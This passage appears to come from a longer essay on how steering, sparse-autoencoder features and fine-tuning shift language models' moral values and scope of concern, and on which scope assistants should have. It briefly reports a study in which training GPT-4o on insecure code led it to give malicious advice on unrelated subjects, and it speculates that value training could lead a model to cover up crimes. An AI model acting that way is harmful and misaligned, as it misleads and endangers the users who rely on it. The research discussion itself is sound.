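Yu and colleagues then built a direction running from authority to care and tested the steered models on a different questionnaire, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic values. His "universalism" means concern for all people and for nature, and his "benevolence" means concern for people one is close to. Steering towards care raised universalism in 11 of the 14 models and benevolence also in 11, but universalism rose relative to benevolence in only six. Most of the models therefore professed more concern for people both near and far, with no consistent shift from one group to the other. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 points within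 the recommended range of steering strengths. Yu and colleagues did not measure whether steering made the models refuse more requests or become more biased or abusive.

Steering a model towards a whole culture can also shift values that weren't the target. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, tried to move three small models towards the average values of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. They used a standard map of cultures with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. Steering along one axis also moved the models 72% to 81% as far along the other. Combining steering with a detailed prompt worked best, but it lowered one model's accuracy on a knowledge test from 61% to 53%.

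The two axes are correlated among real countries too (0.47), so the models may have learned a true pattern. The correlation is still a problem for anyone interested in the scope of moral concern. Only one of the ten questions behind the map concerns strangers, the one about whether most people can be trusted, and it is on the same axis as acceptance of homosexuality and willingness to sign petitions. A developer could not reach Zambia's combination of social conservatism and even-handedness by moving a model along either axis.

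Some experiments directly steer how a model treats outsiders. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), a model played a member of Group A who has trouble with a member of Group B at a film. Steering away from hostility produced a friendly reply, and steering towards it produced one in which the character used a taser. Very strong steering made the text repetitive and incoherent. Showing that steering towards hostility narrowed the model's concern, and didn't just make it violent, would require running the same scene with a troublemaker from Group A.

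### Finding the features behind generosity

A direction averages many things together. To separate them, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a very large set. The features often correspond to recognisable ideas. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* to look for what makes Llama 3.1 8B give money away. The model had 100 units to divide between itself and an anonymous recipient. It gave 46% by default, 49% when the prompt called it a generous decision maker and 22% when the prompt called it a selfish one.

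The researchers picked out the 2,048 features, 0.024% of the total, that differed most consistently between the generous and selfish prompts. When they kept the generous prompt but set one group of 328 of these features to their values from the selfish prompts, giving fell by 10.3 points. The same swap with randomly chosen features from the rest of the 2,048 lowered it by 0.6. The 328 features were also the most active on tasks that need several steps of reasoning.

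A steering direction built from the features also changed the model's behaviour in other games. In one, an investor decides how much to entrust to a partner, who may return some of it. The model invested 16% by default, 43% when steered towards generosity and 3% when steered towards selfishness. Steering barely changed its answers to three number puzzles, so the effect was not simply to push up every number the model produced.

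These experiments are the clearest evidence that a model's altruism has identifiable internal causes, but they only tested generosity towards an anonymous person, so they can't show whether the model would favour a cousin. Steering might also affect how widely a model's concern extends. Some of the features promote words like "split" and "equal", and a model steered towards them might divide $1,000 more evenly between a cousin and a stranger. Asking the steered model the $1,000 question would show whether its preference for equal shares gives way when one recipient is close, as it mostly did among Americans.

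### Training a model on different values

Further training changes a model's weights, so the effect lasts and reaches everyone who uses the model. A small amount of text can be enough. In 2021 Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison of OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 80 short passages written to express chosen values, and human raters judged that its answers fit those values better afterwards. Survey answers can also serve as training text. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes CultureLLM, for which Cheng Li and colleagues took 50 questions and answers from the World Values Survey, reworded them to make more examples, and trained models for nine cultures. These models beat GPT-3.5 on tasks in those cultures' languages, but most of the tasks were like spotting offensive posts, which shows little about what a model would say about how to treat a relative.

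Others train models through rewards. In 2024 Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi had a small Gemma model play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and rewarded it for the sum of both players' earnings, which gave the partner's earnings the same weight as its own. The model learned to cooperate, and this carried over to some other games. The same technique could widen or narrow a model's concern. A trainer would need only a game with two recipients, one described as family, and a reward that weighted them equally or unequally. No published study seems to have done this, or to have trained a model on answers to the $1,000 question.

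Training a model mainly on one language is a less direct approach, and it has not worked well so far. Wedgwood and colleagues tested Jais for Arabic, Airavata for Hindi and a small YandexGPT for Russian. None predicted local opinion better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini, and asking Jais for a prediction moved its answers further from Arab respondents' views. All three are far smaller than GPT-5.4 and Gemini, which may explain much of the result.

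The side effects of training are harder to foresee than those of a prompt. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A model trained on stories of people standing by their relatives might learn to cover up crimes, and one trained on strict impartiality might learn to talk users out of helping their parents. Developers would have to test either model well outside its training examples.

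### What developers ask of their models

The companies that train the most widely used models publish documents describing how the models should behave. The two best-known documents both take positions on universalism, though neither uses its vocabulary. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, in the version of January 2026, says Claude should act on behalf of the people it works for and still care about everyone else. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. The constitution also recommends impartial tests, such as the golden rule and asking which rules one would choose without knowing one's own position in society.

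On cultural difference, it asks Claude to behave in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept, to help people on their own terms, and to be wary of reducing the world's diversity. These aims can conflict, because a test that ignores one's own position favours universalism, and many of the traditions Claude is supposed to respect are not universalist.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules above instructions from businesses that build on its models, and those above the user's. It prohibits some harms to other people whatever the user says. On contested moral questions, the assistant should by default describe the main positions fairly and not push its own. Under a passage added in October 2025, it should also support users' ties to the people around them. This is the closest the Spec comes to communal concern, though the passage is meant to keep users from relying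 on the assistant in place of friends and family.

In both documents, the model serves the user within limits based on harm to others. Neither includes a rule for a user who must choose between her brother and a stranger. A company's description of its model is also weak evidence of how the model behaves.

### Which scope should a model have?

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her write a job reference for a cousin who is barely qualified. An assistant with a universalist default would remind her that other applicants have an equal claim to the job. An assistant that adapted to her community would base its answer on what people there owe their cousins. A loyal assistant would write the strongest honest reference it could. Sauter and Schirmer also consider having assistants refuse to deal with moral dilemmas at all, but reject this because people will increasingly use models to help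 make decisions.

The best argument for the universalist default is that the model lacks the relationships that, on Scheffler's account, create special duties. A model that serves millions of people has no relationship with this woman's family that it lacks with the other applicants' families. Even a committed communal moralist can accept impartiality from a model, as she would from a professor or a judge. But a model that is impartial itself tends to advise users to be impartial too. An assistant that told everyone to split money evenly would be pressing on them a choice that only a minority made in the 60-country survey.

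Adapting to a user's moral views can help an assistant avoid misunderstanding him. For a Moroccan shopkeeper, paying his nephew's school fees may be a plain duty, and advice that treats it as optional generosity misses his question. But the assistant has to find out what his community believes, and nationality is a poor guide. Differences between countries account for only 8.4% of the variation in universalism scores. Even a model that knew every country's true average would therefore cut its typical error in guessing a person's score by only about 4% compared with guessing the overall average, because √(1 − 0.084) is 0.96.

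A model that guesses a user's values from their country would also usually guess badly. Esin Durmus and colleagues found in 2023 that models asked to answer for a country sometimes gave stereotyped reasons. A model that assumes every Indian user puts family first has replaced a Western bias with a stereotype. It also takes sides within families, since a daughter who asks whether she must hand her wages to her uncle may be asking because she doubts the local rule.

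The obvious remedy is to adapt the model to what users say about themselves. Sauter and Schirmer are probably right to doubt that ordinary people can set out a complete moral framework for a machine, but one is rarely necessary. The assistant could, for example, ask the shopkeeper what his brother would expect of him. They also warn that people's greater readiness to break rules for relatives may be a bias, and that a model steered to match it would copy the bias. This worry is harder to answer because universalists and communal moralists disagree about whether that readiness is a bias or a duty, so developers cannot use survey data to decide which parts of human partiality to leave out.

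Ordinary practice supports loyalty to the user. People hire lawyers and agents to take their side, and a buyer could reasonably complain if their assistant gave equal weight to the seller's profit. Limits on lying and on harm to others address the worst abuses, but not the competition that loyalty sets off. If every good assistant polishes its user's references, those users gain no advantage over one another, and applicants without a good assistant fall behind. Each applicant is still better off using one, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

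Loyalty to the user can also conflict with communal morality. Under that morality, the shopkeeper is obliged to pay his nephew's school fees, but an assistant devoted to the shopkeeper's own interests might help him get out of it. The assistant would still be within every published limit, because refusing to pay a nephew's school fees is not the kind of harm those limits cover.
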